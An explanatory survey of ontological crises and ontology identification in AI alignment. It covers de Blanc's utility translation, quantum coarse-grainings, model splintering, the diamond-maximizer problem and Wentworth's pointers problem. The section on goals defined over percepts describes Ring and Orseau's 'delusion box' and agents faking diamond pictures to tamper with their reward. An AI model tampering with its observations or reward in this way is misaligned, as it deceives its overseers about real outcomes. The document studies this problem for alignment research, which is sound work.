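# Coarse-graining choice and ontology identification for AI world models

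## World models, coarse-grainings and refinements

A world model is an agent's internal model of its environment, which the agent uses to predict the results of its actions. The model's ontology is the set of states, objects and variables it uses to describe the environment. Every such description leaves out detail, because it groups detailed states of the world into fewer classes and tracks only the class. Physicists call this kind of grouping a coarse-graining. Often several groupings are possible, and someone has to choose between them. Ontology identification is a related problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The task is to find what in a machine's learned world model corresponds to a concept that people care about.

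The two problems overlap whenever someone defines an AI's goal in terms of the concepts in its world model. Engineers improve world models, and a learning agent may improve its own. The improved model may divide the world differently and have no variable for the thing the goal was about. It is then unclear what determines a goal that was defined as a function of the old model's variables. Quantum physics has a sharper version of this difficulty, because one quantum system admits many descriptions that cannot be combined into one, and the theory gives no basis for preferring any of them. Little published work connects the physics with the question about AI.

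### World models and goals

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their minds. In the paper's own account, a world model represents the environment's hidden state, how observations arise from that state, and how the state changes when the agent acts.

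*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) gives a stricter definition. It defines an interface as the probabilities of all sequences of outcomes given the agent's sequence of actions. A world model is then any set of states that could underlie the interface and that meets two conditions. Given the present state and action, the past must not help predict the present outcome, and future actions must not affect earlier states.

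Many different models meet these conditions for the same interface. Rosas and colleagues prove that a list of all the agent's past actions and observations always does. An agent could therefore replace a model that has a variable for "the door is locked" with one that holds only past commands and sensor readings, without changing its predictions. No amount of data about actions and outcomes can distinguish the two models. However, the goal of keeping the door locked is easy to write down in the first model and has no obvious counterpart in the second.

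Researchers usually write such a goal as a utility function U, which assigns each state of the model a number, higher for better states. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that models the world with classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the designers can define U in terms of atomic motion. If the agent then adopts a quantum ontology, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, U is undefined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis and tries to resolve it with a translation map φ from the states of the new ontology to those of the old. The agent scores a new state s by U(φ(s)). If the map is random, the agent averages U over the old states that φ might return.

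Whether a good φ exists depends on how the two ontologies divide up the world.

### Two partitions of a die

A partition of a set divides it into non-empty groups, or cells, so that every element lies in exactly one cell. The faces of a die can be partitioned into odd and even, {1,3,5} and {2,4,6}, or into low and high, {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}. A classical coarse-graining is a partition of a system's detailed states. For example, someone who tracks only whether a die roll is odd or even knows which cell the face is in, but not which face it is.

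*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) calls a partition X finer than a partition Y, or a refinement of Y, if any two elements that share a cell of X also share a cell of Y. Anyone who knows which cell of X an element is in can then work out its cell of Y. Neither of the die's partitions refines the other, because 1 and 2 are both low but differ in parity, while 1 and 5 are both odd but only 1 is low. Their common refinement puts two faces in the same cell exactly when both partitions do, which gives four cells: {1,3}, {2}, {5} and {4,6}.

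Suppose an agent's utility is 1 when the die shows an even number and 0 otherwise. If the agent tracks the common refinement, it can assign each cell an exact utility: 1 for {2} and {4,6}, and 0 for {1,3} and {5}. These values are the same whether or not the die is loaded. If the agent tracks only low and high, it can assign only expected utilities, because each cell contains both even and odd faces. With a fair die, the expected utility is 1/3 for low, which has one even face, and 2/3 for high, which has two. Loading the die could change these values.

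The construction works for any two partitions of the same set. Each element lies in exactly one cell of each partition, so we can label it with that pair of cells. Grouping the elements by label gives a partition that refines both. Some pairs may go unused. For example, parity together with "shows a 2 or not" gives three cells rather than four, because no face is both odd and equal to 2.

The finest partition puts every element in its own cell, so it refines all the others. In classical mechanics, the elements are points in phase space, each a complete list of positions and momenta. Griffiths points out in *Choice of Consistent Family, and Quantum Incompatibility* that the ultimate refinement of all classical coarse-grainings is the system's exact trajectory through phase space. Riedel, Zurek and Zwolak (2016) note in *The Objective past of a quantum universe* that quantum theory has no unique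 fine-grained description compatible with all the coarse-grained ones.

The argument needs both partitions to divide the same set, but a new world model may well have a different set of states. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) uses a distinction from Karni and Vierø's theory of how people become aware of new possibilities. In a refinement, the agent draws finer distinctions among the same states, while in an expansion, the set of states grows. For example, if the die can also land on its edge, odd and even no longer cover all the outcomes. One can add a third cell for "neither", but the old utility function doesn't assign it a utility. Refinement can also raise a question of value, since an agent that assigned one utility to a whole cell may be unsure whether that utility is right for all its parts. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) extends the theory of refinement to uncertainty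 about utilities as well as probabilities.

### Coarse-grainings in quantum theory

The argument also needs every element to lie definitely inside or outside each cell, which is true for the die but not in quantum theory. Quantum theory describes the state of a system by a vector |ψ⟩ of length 1 in a space called a Hilbert space. A yes-or-no property corresponds to a subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin, and the property's projector P takes each vector to its component within that subspace. If |ψ⟩ lies in the subspace, P leaves it unchanged and the system has the property. If |ψ⟩ is perpendicular to the subspace, P sends it to zero and the system lacks the property. Most vectors are neither in the subspace nor perpendicular to it, and for them the theory gives only a probability for the property, equal to the squared length of P|ψ⟩ by the Born rule.

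*A brief introduction to observational entropy* (Šafránek, Aguirre and colleagues, 2020) defines a quantum coarse-graining as a set of projectors onto mutually perpendicular subspaces that together make up the whole space. The subspaces take the place of cells that do not overlap and leave nothing out.

The smallest example is the spin of an electron or a silver atom. Along any axis it has only two possible values, up and down, and silver atoms that pass through an uneven magnetic field accordingly come out in two beams. The Hilbert space has two dimensions. Up and down along a vertical axis z are two perpendicular vectors, |z+⟩ and |z−⟩. Up and down along a horizontal axis x are another perpendicular pair in the same space, turned by 45 degrees:

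|x+⟩ = (|z+⟩ + |z−⟩)/√2 and |x−⟩ = (|z+⟩ − |z−⟩)/√2.

Each pair gives a coarse-graining, and as fine a one as this space allows.

If an atom is in the state |z+⟩, applying the projector for "up along z" changes nothing, and then applying the one for "up along x" leaves a vector of squared length 1/2. In the opposite order, the x projector leaves squared length 1/2 and the z projector halves it to 1/4. Because the order matters, physicists say that the two projectors do not commute. By the formula that Šafránek and colleagues use for successive measurements, the probability of finding the atom up along both axes is 1/2 if one measures z first and 1/4 if one measures x first. With a die, the order in which one checks parity and height never affects the result.

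When all the projectors of two coarse-grainings commute, their non-zero products form a common refinement, just as the intersections of cells did for the die. Spin along z and spin along x have no common refinement. It would have to be a set of perpendicular subspaces that combine to form both the line for "up along z" and the line for "up along x". A line can't be built from smaller subspaces, so both lines would have to belong to the set. But they are at 45 degrees to each other, so they can't both belong to a perpendicular set.

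Griffiths (2011) reaches the same conclusion in *A Consistent Quantum Ontology* by noting that every line in this space already represents "up" along some direction, so none is left to represent "up along z and up along x". Griffiths therefore treats that phrase as meaningless, neither true nor false. Birkhoff and von Neumann, the founders of quantum logic, treated it as false, and had to give up the distributive law of ordinary logic to avoid a contradiction. Under either reading, the z and x descriptions still have no common refinement.

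A single coarse description can also have refinements that exclude one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Consistent Histories Approach to Quantum Mechanics* gives the example of an oscillator with discrete energy levels. The coarse property is that its energy is no higher than the second-lowest level. One refinement specifies which of the two lowest levels the oscillator occupies. Another uses two superpositions of those levels, (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, and neither superposition has a definite energy. No description can contain both refinements. A goal that depends only on the coarse property can be evaluated under either refinement, but a goal about which level the oscillator occupies can be evaluated only under the first. When descriptions cover sequences of events instead of single moments, the same freedom leads to what Riedel and colleagues call the set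 selection problem.

### Three relations between an old ontology and a new one

Three relations between the two ontologies affect what happens to a goal. Research on abstraction in AI has studied two of them, and the third comes from quantum theory. Listing them together is a synthesis, not an established classification.

The old ontology may be an exact coarse-graining of the new one. Each new state then belongs to exactly one old state, and predicting in the new model and grouping the results gives the same predictions as the old model. This happens, for example, when an agent that registered only the parity of a die roll starts to see the individual faces. The translation map is deterministic, and the goal carries over without loss once someone has found the map. An agent that switches from parity to low and high can also preserve its goal this way if it adopts the common refinement of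 the two partitions.

More often the fit is approximate. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, observe that exact abstraction groups only situations that are identical in every relevant respect, so it doesn't help when no two situations are exactly alike. They instead group nearly identical situations and prove limits on how much worse the resulting behaviour can be. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) measures the mismatch between a detailed causal model and a simplified one with a number η, which is 0 when the match is exact.

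In a small example from de Blanc, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to be at the right-hand end, then discovers that there are five cells. Crossing the corridor takes three steps in the old model and four in the new, so no grouping of five cells into four can make the predictions agree. The best map that de Blanc's program found sends each end to the corresponding end, and the middle cell to either of the two old inner cells with a probability of about one half. This map preserves the agent's goal. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the new utility function would also have given about half credit for standing in the middle.

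Finally, the old and new ontologies may have no common refinement. Let the old utility be 1 for spin up along z and 0 for spin down, and let the new ontology contain only up and down along x. The Born rule still provides a translation map, since each x state gives "up along z" with probability 1/2. But the translated utility is then 1/2 for both x states, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. The agent that saw only low and high on the die could recover parity by refining its description, but no refinement of the x description contains spin along z.

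This holds for an agent confined to one coarse-graining, but an agent whose ontology was the whole state vector could still compute the probability of spin up along z. Incompatibility also comes in degrees. For a particle of total spin S, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry divides the spin components by S and shows that their failure to commute then shrinks roughly as 1/S. This failure is negligible for something the size of a spinning golf ball. Two coarse-grainings of everyday objects may therefore be close enough to commuting that an approximate common refinement exists.

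## What happens to a goal when the world model is replaced

An agent in an ontological crisis can still predict the results of its actions, but it has no utility function to rank them by, so it can't plan. De Blanc's temperature agent would have this problem once it adopted a quantum ontology.

Designers have a reason to run this risk. They can write a utility function by hand only for an ontology they understand, usually one they designed, and an agent that never improves on that ontology won't be very powerful. De Blanc therefore looks for a procedure that translates utility functions automatically. The programmer would write the function once, for an ontology they understand, and before anyone switches the agent on, the procedure would translate it into every other ontology the agent might come to believe in.

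### De Blanc's translation method

The method works on finite state models, which have a finite number of hidden states that the agent does not observe directly. At each time step, the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor reading with probabilities that depend on the new state. For each action x, a transition matrix Tˣ lists the probabilities of the next state, with one column for each present state. An output matrix A lists the probabilities of the sensor readings, also with one column for each state. This is still a standard setup. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, also defines a world model by which states produce which observations and how actions change the state.

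Let the subscript 0 mark the old model and 1 the new one. The translation map φ is a matrix with one column for each new state, listing the probabilities of the old states that the new state might correspond to. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are copies of each other, φ should match their states one to one, and if they are nearly copies, it should come close. Because a one-to-one matching can be reversed, De Blanc also looks for a second map from old states to new ones, which he calls φ⁻¹, although it may not be a true inverse.

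The two maps should let each model simulate the other, which computer scientists call bisimulation. A state of the new model can be translated into the old ontology with φ, advanced by the old model's transition for an action x, and translated back with φ⁻¹. The result should be close to the new model's direct prediction, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. The same should hold with the models exchanged. The sensor readings should also match, with A₀φ close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

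De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two probability distributions p and q it is D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when they are equal and grows when q gives a low probability to something that is likely under p. For two matrices, one adds up the divergences of their columns. The method chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

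(The formula printed in de Blanc's paper has an extra map in each of the last two terms, so the sizes of the matrices don't agree. The version here follows the paper's description in words.)

A reader in the online discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* asked why de Blanc had chosen this divergence, which changes if one swaps p and q. The paper gives no reason. It consistently uses the model's own predictions as p and the translated ones as q, so a translation incurs an infinite penalty if it rules out something the model allows. Swapping them would penalize different mistakes and could select a different φ, so the agent's new goal depends partly on a choice that neither model determines.

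### The corridor

De Blanc tried the method on the agent whose four-cell corridor turns out to have five cells. The agent can move left or right, and it stays put if it tries to move past an end. Its sensors show whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal was to stand at the right end, and de Blanc thinks it should still go there. One could also argue, though less convincingly, that it should stand one step short of the right end, since the corridor is longer than expected.

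The program searched by hill-climbing, starting with random maps and making small improvements until no small change helped. Different starting points led to several such local optima. The table shows the best φ from ten runs, with the cells numbered from the left. The last row is an added calculation for a different goal, in which the old cells are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
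|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell under φ | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about half each | 3 | 4 |
| Utility, if the goal is the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility, if the old cells are worth 0 to 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

Following a single move tests how well the two models simulate each other. In the new model, an agent that moves left from cell 4 is certain to land in cell 3. Going through the old model instead, new cell 4 becomes old cell 3, the move leads to old cell 2, and φ⁻¹ sends that to new cell 2 with probability 0.715 and to new cell 3 with probability 0.270. So the translated prediction is that the agent has probably skipped a cell. De Blanc remarks that translating a state there and back nearly recovers it. This holds for the ends, and fairly well for the old inner cells, which return to themselves with probability about 0.85. But the new middle cell returns to itself with probability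 only 0.276, and is more likely to come back as either one of its neighbours.

The translated goal is nevertheless the one de Blanc wanted, in large part because of the sensors. The agent can detect the right end in both models, and the sensor terms in the sum match the two right ends to each other. Sensor readings don't distinguish the inner cells from one another, so translating a goal about one of them depends entirely on the transitions, where the fit is poor.

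De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large ontologies. The method assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions, and that both models use time steps of the same length. De Blanc leaves continuous models to others. The method therefore doesn't cover the temperature agent that motivated it, since in quantum theory even a single spin has a continuum of possible states.

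When there are several local optima, a more thorough search might find one map that beats all the others, but maps can also tie exactly for the best score. As an example that is not de Blanc's, suppose both models include a hidden lamp that is either red or green, never changes, and has no effect on anything the agent senses. One map matches red with red and another matches red with green. Both make the sum exactly zero, but they translate the goal "the lamp is red" into opposite goals. The names of the colours can't break the tie, because φ is supposed to ignore names. De Blanc's criterion can therefore determine a goal only to the extent that the agent's actions and readings distinguish the states.

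Colthurst (2013) suggests that the agent should rarely have to construct φ from scratch, because the evidence for a new ontology usually suggests a map as well. For instance, special relativity limited relative velocities to the speed of light, but it also explained how to combine velocities and how accelerations change them. This describes physics well, because people expect a new physical theory to account for the successes of the old one. But when engineers retrain a neural network from scratch, they get no explanation of how its new ontology relates to the old one.

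### When one old state becomes many

Colthurst's larger objection applies even when φ is correct. Suppose an agent lives on a line with positions 0 to 9, and its utility equals its position. It then learns that the line really has positions 0 to 99, ten for each old one. The map φ divides the new position by ten and rounds down, so the translated utility is 0 for positions 0 to 9, 1 for positions 10 to 19, and so on up to 9 for positions 90 to 99. An agent at position 90 now has no reason to continue to 99, while a single step from 89 to 90 raises its utility by 1.

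Colthurst would prefer a smooth function such as x/10. To find one in general, the agent would start with a prior over all utility functions on the new states. It would then pick the function with the highest prior among those that preserve the old utilities on average, so that the mean over all the new states belonging to one old state equals that state's old utility. (Strictly speaking, x/10 fails this test, because its mean over positions 0 to 9 is 0.45 instead of 0. Subtracting 0.45 everywhere fixes this and changes none of the agent's preferences.)

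The designers would have to supply the prior along with the goal. Colthurst calls its contents meta-preferences and suggests, for example, that states connected by a single action should have similar utilities, and that the prior should favor simple functions over complicated ones. If the designers made a robot risk-averse about one resource and it later discovered a second, the old utility function would not determine how much risk it should take with the second.

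A commenter replied to Colthurst that de Blanc's φ is random, so the translated utility is an average and can change smoothly. The last row of the table partly supports this. The middle cell gets an intermediate value of 1.5, but the utility rises in uneven steps of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, whereas a straight line would rise by 0.75 each time. The smoothing is also a by-product, since de Blanc's criterion compares predictions and ignores utilities. If the agent can tell exactly which old position each new one belongs to, φ is no longer random and the translated utility becomes a staircase again.

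The staircase utility may even be correct. If the old positions were rooms and the goal was to be in the last room, anywhere in that room is equally good, and a smoothed utility would add a pointless preference for the far wall. If the old positions were a rough measure of distance, the smoothed utility is better. The old utility function is the same in both cases, so no procedure that uses only that function and φ can determine which was meant.

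### Agents that keep their first ontology

An agent might avoid this problem by never changing its ontology. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior over hypotheses, and evidence only shifts probability among them. If the designers state the goal and every hypothesis in the same ontology, the utility function stays defined whatever the agent learns. On this view, the problem arises only for agents built to switch ontologies.

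Suppose the agent considers only four-cell corridors, but allows each move to fail with some unknown probability p. It always needs four moves to cross the real corridor from left to right, so it has to conclude that exactly one of the first three failed. The probability of this is 3p(1−p)³, which is at most about 0.32. Under the agent's model, each crossing is therefore mildly surprising, and a long run of them is very improbable. A five-cell model would predict every crossing with certainty, but the agent doesn't consider one. The agent can still pursue the goal of standing at the right end, which it can see, but if its goal concerns an inner cell, its behaviour will depend on failures that never happened.

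The LessWrong page *ontology identification* describes AIXI-atomic, an idealised agent. Each of its hypotheses is a simulated universe of classical atoms, linked to the agent's webcam by a known function. Its goal is to maximise the amount of diamond, which is also defined in terms of atoms. If its hypotheses are rich enough, one of them might be a universe in which atoms make up an enormous computer that calculates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. That hypothesis could predict very well, but the agent's goal would then concern the atoms in and around the imaginary computer, and diamonds in the calculated world would not count.

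Such an agent never faces an undefined utility function, but its designers are hardly better off. The agent also can't avoid the problem by making predictions with its best model and keeping the old one only to score them. To score a predicted outcome, it would need φ to decide which state in the old model the outcome counts as.

### Goals defined over percepts

Replacing the model doesn't change one part of the ontology, the set of possible sequences of percepts (the inputs the agent receives). De Blanc points out that a goal defined entirely in terms of percepts avoids the crisis. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, works this way. It weighs every computable explanation of its percepts and tries to maximise a reward that is one of its inputs. If quantum explanations start predicting better than classical ones, AIXI gives them more weight and keeps maximising the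 same reward.

De Blanc rejects this approach because an agent's builders care about what it does to the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may try to manipulate the system that produces it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) recounts a more precise version of this worry from Ring and Orseau, who imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own observations. The agent can receive the maximum reward of 1 at every step with the box, but averages some lower r without it. If the agent assigns probability P to the box existing, trying to use it is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). For r = 0.9, trying to use the box is better once P exceeds about 0.91, and the agent can raise P by exploring. Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs.

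Hibbard proposes computing utility in two steps. The agent first infers the most probable model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, then assigns utility to the states of that model. Hibbard compares this to caring about one's dogs when they are out of sight. The owner believes they are resting in the kitchen and wants them to be happy there, whatever the owner sees or hears. An agent with such a goal has a reason to avoid the delusion box, because the box would make its model less accurate.

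A drawback is that the designers must define the goal before they know what the learned model will look like. Hibbard proposes that they write specifications, which could be descriptions, images or almost anything else, for the agent to match to structures in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard accepts that this won't work in every environment, but expects it to work for agents that people design for the physical world. The ontological crisis can also recur, because the agent has to match the specifications again whenever new evidence makes a different model the most probable one.

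Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI from rewards to a much wider class of utility functions over whole histories of actions and percepts. They say this class covers several earlier proposals, including one of Hibbard's. Hibbard's utility fits because it is formally a function of the history too. The history determines the most probable model, and with it the probabilities of the hidden states. Changing the model never makes a function of the history undefined. But a designer who wants a door to stay locked has to write a function that picks out the histories in which the door really is locked, and this takes the same inference and matching as before.

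Even with functions of this kind, designers must decide how to interpret the AIXI hypotheses that predict only a finite number of percepts. They can interpret them as a chance that the agent dies, in which case they must also decide what a history that ends is worth. Wyeth and Hutter consider it just as natural to interpret them as ignorance about what comes next, which requires a different calculation of expected utility.

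Another option is to let the agent learn its goal together with its ontology. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games. The agent knows which actions it can take but not what they do. It infers the objects in the game, their types and their relations, and it keeps a list of candidate goals that it can revise as it learns. It therefore has no fixed goal to translate. But a game has a reward that the agent can discover, while the agent's environment may contain no comparable evidence of what a designer intended.

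### Rescuing the utility function

Translating an old goal into a new world model assumes that the goal is worth keeping. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes ontological crises as cases in which things we value turn out not to be part of better models of the world. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against responding by ceasing to value those things, using the example of imaginary people who value warmth for its own sake.

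In Yudkowsky's example, people value heat, and scientists then prove that heat is disordered kinetic energy. Yudkowsky argues that warm water is still as warm as it ever was, because heat consists of moving particles. People might despair that "there is really no such thing as heat". That may sound like a result in physics, but on this account it is a value judgement that heat matters only if it is one of the basic ingredients of the universe. Yudkowsky proposes instead that when X turns out to be made of Y, one should feel about Y as one felt about X, unless there is some further reason not to.

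Yudkowsky concedes that someone who has lost all concern for warmth and someone who values disordered kinetic energy are both consistent, and that neither could argue the other out of their position. His argument is meant for people who are still confused, and it rests on the intuition that it isn't sensible to end up valuing nothing.

The default can also be hard to apply. People who valued the heat of a fire and the heat of chili peppers as one thing may go on valuing both or change their minds when they learn that the two are physically different. Others may have adopted the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric and that this fluid makes warmth good. Yudkowsky thinks they can go back to how they felt about warmth before they had a theory, and connect that feeling to the new physics. He doesn't think they should look for the nearest thing to caloric, which might be electricity.

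Something similar would help de Blanc's temperature agent, although neither author draws the connection. Its designers wanted a certain temperature, and they wrote the goal in terms of atomic motion only because classical physics explains temperature that way. Quantum statistical mechanics also defines temperature, so the designers could restate their original wish in its terms. The agent can't do this if it has only the function of atomic motion. It would need access to the designers or to a record of what they wanted.

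Arbital leaves open how far back to go. Someone who believes in private property might learn that everything is made of atoms and that bodies constantly exchange atoms with the air. They may simply decide that people can own changing collections of atoms. Their belief in property didn't depend on a mistake about atoms, so there is no obvious reason to abandon it and start again from feelings about fairness.

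### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for a wider group of cases, in which a concept that worked well in one model breaks down in the next. Armstrong's *“Generalised” models* lists the physics of Aristotle, Newton, relativity and quantum theory as one such series of models, and the successive theories of gases as another. Moral concepts can splinter too. "Honour is vital" may once have seemed a clear principle, but honour has since separated into reputation, integrity, chastity and other things that need not go together.

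In Armstrong's formal version, a map q sends situations in the new model to situations in the old one. The translated reward R* must match the old reward R, so that R*(e) = R(q(e)) for every new situation e where q is defined. This is de Blanc's composition with a deterministic map instead of a random one. But q may be defined for only some of the new situations, and the equation doesn't constrain R* on the rest.

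Suppose a sorting machine has encountered only two kinds of object, red smooth cubes that stay dark at night and blue furred eggs that glow. Its reward is the number of objects of the first kind. In a more detailed model, the reward could be the number of red objects, smooth objects, cubes or dark objects, or any weighted average of the four counts. All these rewards agree on every object so far. Then the machine encounters a red, dark, furred egg, an example from Armstrong's slides. The egg's score is the weight on "red" plus the weight on "dark", which can be anything from 0 to 1. The machine therefore has too many candidate rewards, unlike de Blanc's agent, which began with no utility function for its new ontology.

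Armstrong would have the machine treat such disagreement between candidate translations as a warning, and either act cautiously or ask people what they want. Some pair of candidates would always disagree if contrived ones were included, such as a reward that counts all red objects except one particular cube. Armstrong therefore compares only simple or natural translations, but has no exact definition of these.

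The order of the upgrades can also matter. If the machine tracks only colour when it leaves its training environment, its reward is clearly a count of red objects, and it will probably stay that way when the machine later starts to track shape. If it starts to track shape during training, when every red object is also a cube, the reward could just as well be a count of cubes. Each upgrade in a series can thus look natural while the machine gradually adopts an interpretation of its reward that training did not determine. Armstrong advises comparing every new model directly with the one from training.

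## Locating a human concept inside a learned world model

The designers of Armstrong's sorting machine could read its variables, such as colour and shape. When engineers train a large neural network to predict sensor data, nobody chooses its variables. The network may well track something that corresponds to a locked door or a living person, but no label shows where. Ontology identification is the search for the parts of the network that correspond to such human concepts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the task as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's, so that people can turn goals in their own terms into goals the AI can use.

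An agent in an ontological crisis has a goal in one formal model and must translate it into another. De Blanc's translation map works only if someone can write out both models in full. In ontology identification, people look for a concept from their own mental model in a model they didn't write. The problem can therefore arise even with a network that never changes after training. If the network keeps learning, people may have to find the concept again after each change.

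### The diamond maximizer

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers the task of writing a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond, a deliberately simple goal. The program has unlimited computing power, runs on a computer sealed off from the rest of the world, and meets no other agents like itself. The amount of diamond also seems to have an exact definition, which is the number of carbon atoms joined by covalent bonds (shared electrons) to four other carbon atoms.

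The designers can still fail if they are wrong about what diamonds ultimately consist of, or if they are right but unable to find diamonds in the agent's model.

Suppose the agent's first model consists of atoms. It stores each atom as a token with a number for the element, 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the tokens of type 6 whose list contains exactly four tokens of type 6. This is easy to program and very nearly right. (An exception that Arbital doesn't mention is neopentane, a gas whose molecules each have a central carbon atom bonded to four others. But only one in five of its carbon atoms counts, so the agent would still do better with diamond.)

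The agent then learns that atoms have parts. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but no token of type 6. Intuitively, the carbon atoms it had been counting were always nuclei with six protons, so it should now count those nuclei. Arbital calls this redefinition utility rebinding and says that nobody has even a candidate formula for it, although de Blanc's method is arguably one for small, finite models.

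The new model also separates atoms that the old one treated as identical. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than carbon-12 but forms the same bonds, so it is unclear whether the old concept includes it. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone could know everything about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees, because people formed the old category without considering beings that have only some of the parts of a human mind. Learning more physics won't settle whether carbon-14 counts, either. Arbital suggests setting such edge cases aside and first finding a rule that at least gets carbon-12 right.

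Arbital says only that there may be something beneath protons and quarks, but quantum field theory already makes the definition even vaguer. Electrons are identical, so no particular electron belongs to a particular atom. Whether two nuclei share a bond depends on how the electrons are distributed around them. This is a matter of degree, so the designers would need a cut-off. A quantum state can also be a superposition of different numbers of bonds, and the agent would need a rule for scoring it, such as taking an average. Almost any sensible cut-off gives the same count for an ordinary diamond, but an agent that searches every possible arrangement of matter for the highest score might find something strange that only just passes the cut-off and is easier to make than diamond.

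Any agent with limited computing power would use a map with several levels, thinking about wing shapes when it designs an aircraft and about atoms when it does chemistry. It could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered a new particle, so a change in representation may cause trouble before new physics does. According to Arbital, nobody has worked out how to do probability theory with such maps, even given infinite computing power.

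### Attempts to point at diamond

Rewarding an agent for pictures of diamonds fails, like other goals defined over percepts, because the agent can fake the pictures. AIXI-atomic avoids this problem but considers only universes made of classical atoms. The problem with this restriction, Arbital explains, is that an agent that gives zero probability to universes made of quarks behaves exactly like one that believes in them but is indifferent to what happens there. Restricting the agent to classical atoms therefore amounts to valuing only diamonds whose carbon atoms have no parts.

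A less drastic restriction would require every hypothesis to use a language that people can read. Arbital's example is the dynamic Bayesian network, a set of variables with arrows showing which influence which over time. Such networks are very general, and they let people ask what caused a picture of a diamond. But a network might predict well by simulating some other program that models the world, and its variables would then describe that program's workings.

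If the model is readable, the designers could search it by description, much as Hibbard proposed. They would look for things that consist of six Xs, six Ys and six Zs and that bond to four similar things in a tetrahedron. They would have to guess how the model might represent these properties. The choice of description also affects what they would find. If X, Y and Z are electrons, protons and neutrons, the description matches carbon-12 but not carbon-13, which makes up about 1% of natural carbon.

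Alternatively, the designers could show the agent labelled pictures and define diamond as whatever caused them. The agent would then have to pick the right cause, because the camera and the lighting also cause the pictures. Arbital also describes a stranger worry called Christiano's hack. An AI that can model distant superintelligences has to consider that they might simulate many AIs just like it, which could make the superintelligences the most probable cause of its data.

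To ask its programmers about anything ambiguous, the agent would have to find them in its new model. If its definition of a programmer refers to carbon atoms, it would face the same problem again.

Paul Christiano objected in the comments on the essay that this makes the problem look harder than it is, largely because the diamond example is so simple that people are tempted to write the definition by hand. He argued that nobody expects to write down human values in a fixed ontology. An agent that had learned from experience what a programmer is could use the same mechanism to work out what a programmer is under new physics, and its beliefs would probably adjust without any special step.

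*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022) describes a scenario in which simple training methods give an AI a lasting interest in diamonds without making it maximise them. Nate Soares replied that careless training would produce goals about glittering things, stones with stylised cuts, or being close to diamonds. In the exchange recorded in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Turner answered that such goals might accompany a goal about diamonds instead of replacing it, and that fairly simple interventions would plausibly solve the problem. Both agree that training could pick out the wrong concept, but they disagree about how hard this is to prevent.

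### The pointers problem

Unlike diamonds, the things a person values may not exist. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. That person wants more than to believe the ghosts are happy, and would object if an AI tricked them into believing it. But if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what else the AI could provide.

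Wentworth represents the person as an agent with a causal model over variables X, who chooses actions to maximise the expected utility E[u(X)]. Most of these variables are latent, meaning the person infers them and never observes them directly. Trees and other people's feelings are both latent, since the eyes receive only light. The utility u depends on the actual values of the variables, but the person has only estimates to base choices on. Someone can therefore want a friend who vanished ten years ago to be living happily, even if they never find out whether the friend is. The model can even cover strangers the person will never think about, because the person works out its details only when a decision requires them.

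To help a person, an AI has to find something to stand in for X. Wentworth's pointers problem is to determine which functions of which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, and what "correspond" means. The AI will make the person's mistakes if it adopts their model, but u may be undefined if it uses a better one.

Asking people directly doesn't avoid this. Suppose an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank them. People will rank a world low if they see mass graves in its news, but they won't notice a massacre that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that they want massacres to stay out of the news. If it asks them to rank its actions instead, their answers depend on how well they can predict the effects. Someone from before modern science could not rank a plan that involved genetic engineering,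 because nothing in their model of the world corresponds to it.

Behaviour reveals even less, because a person may care about people whom their choices will never affect, and those choices contain no evidence that they care.

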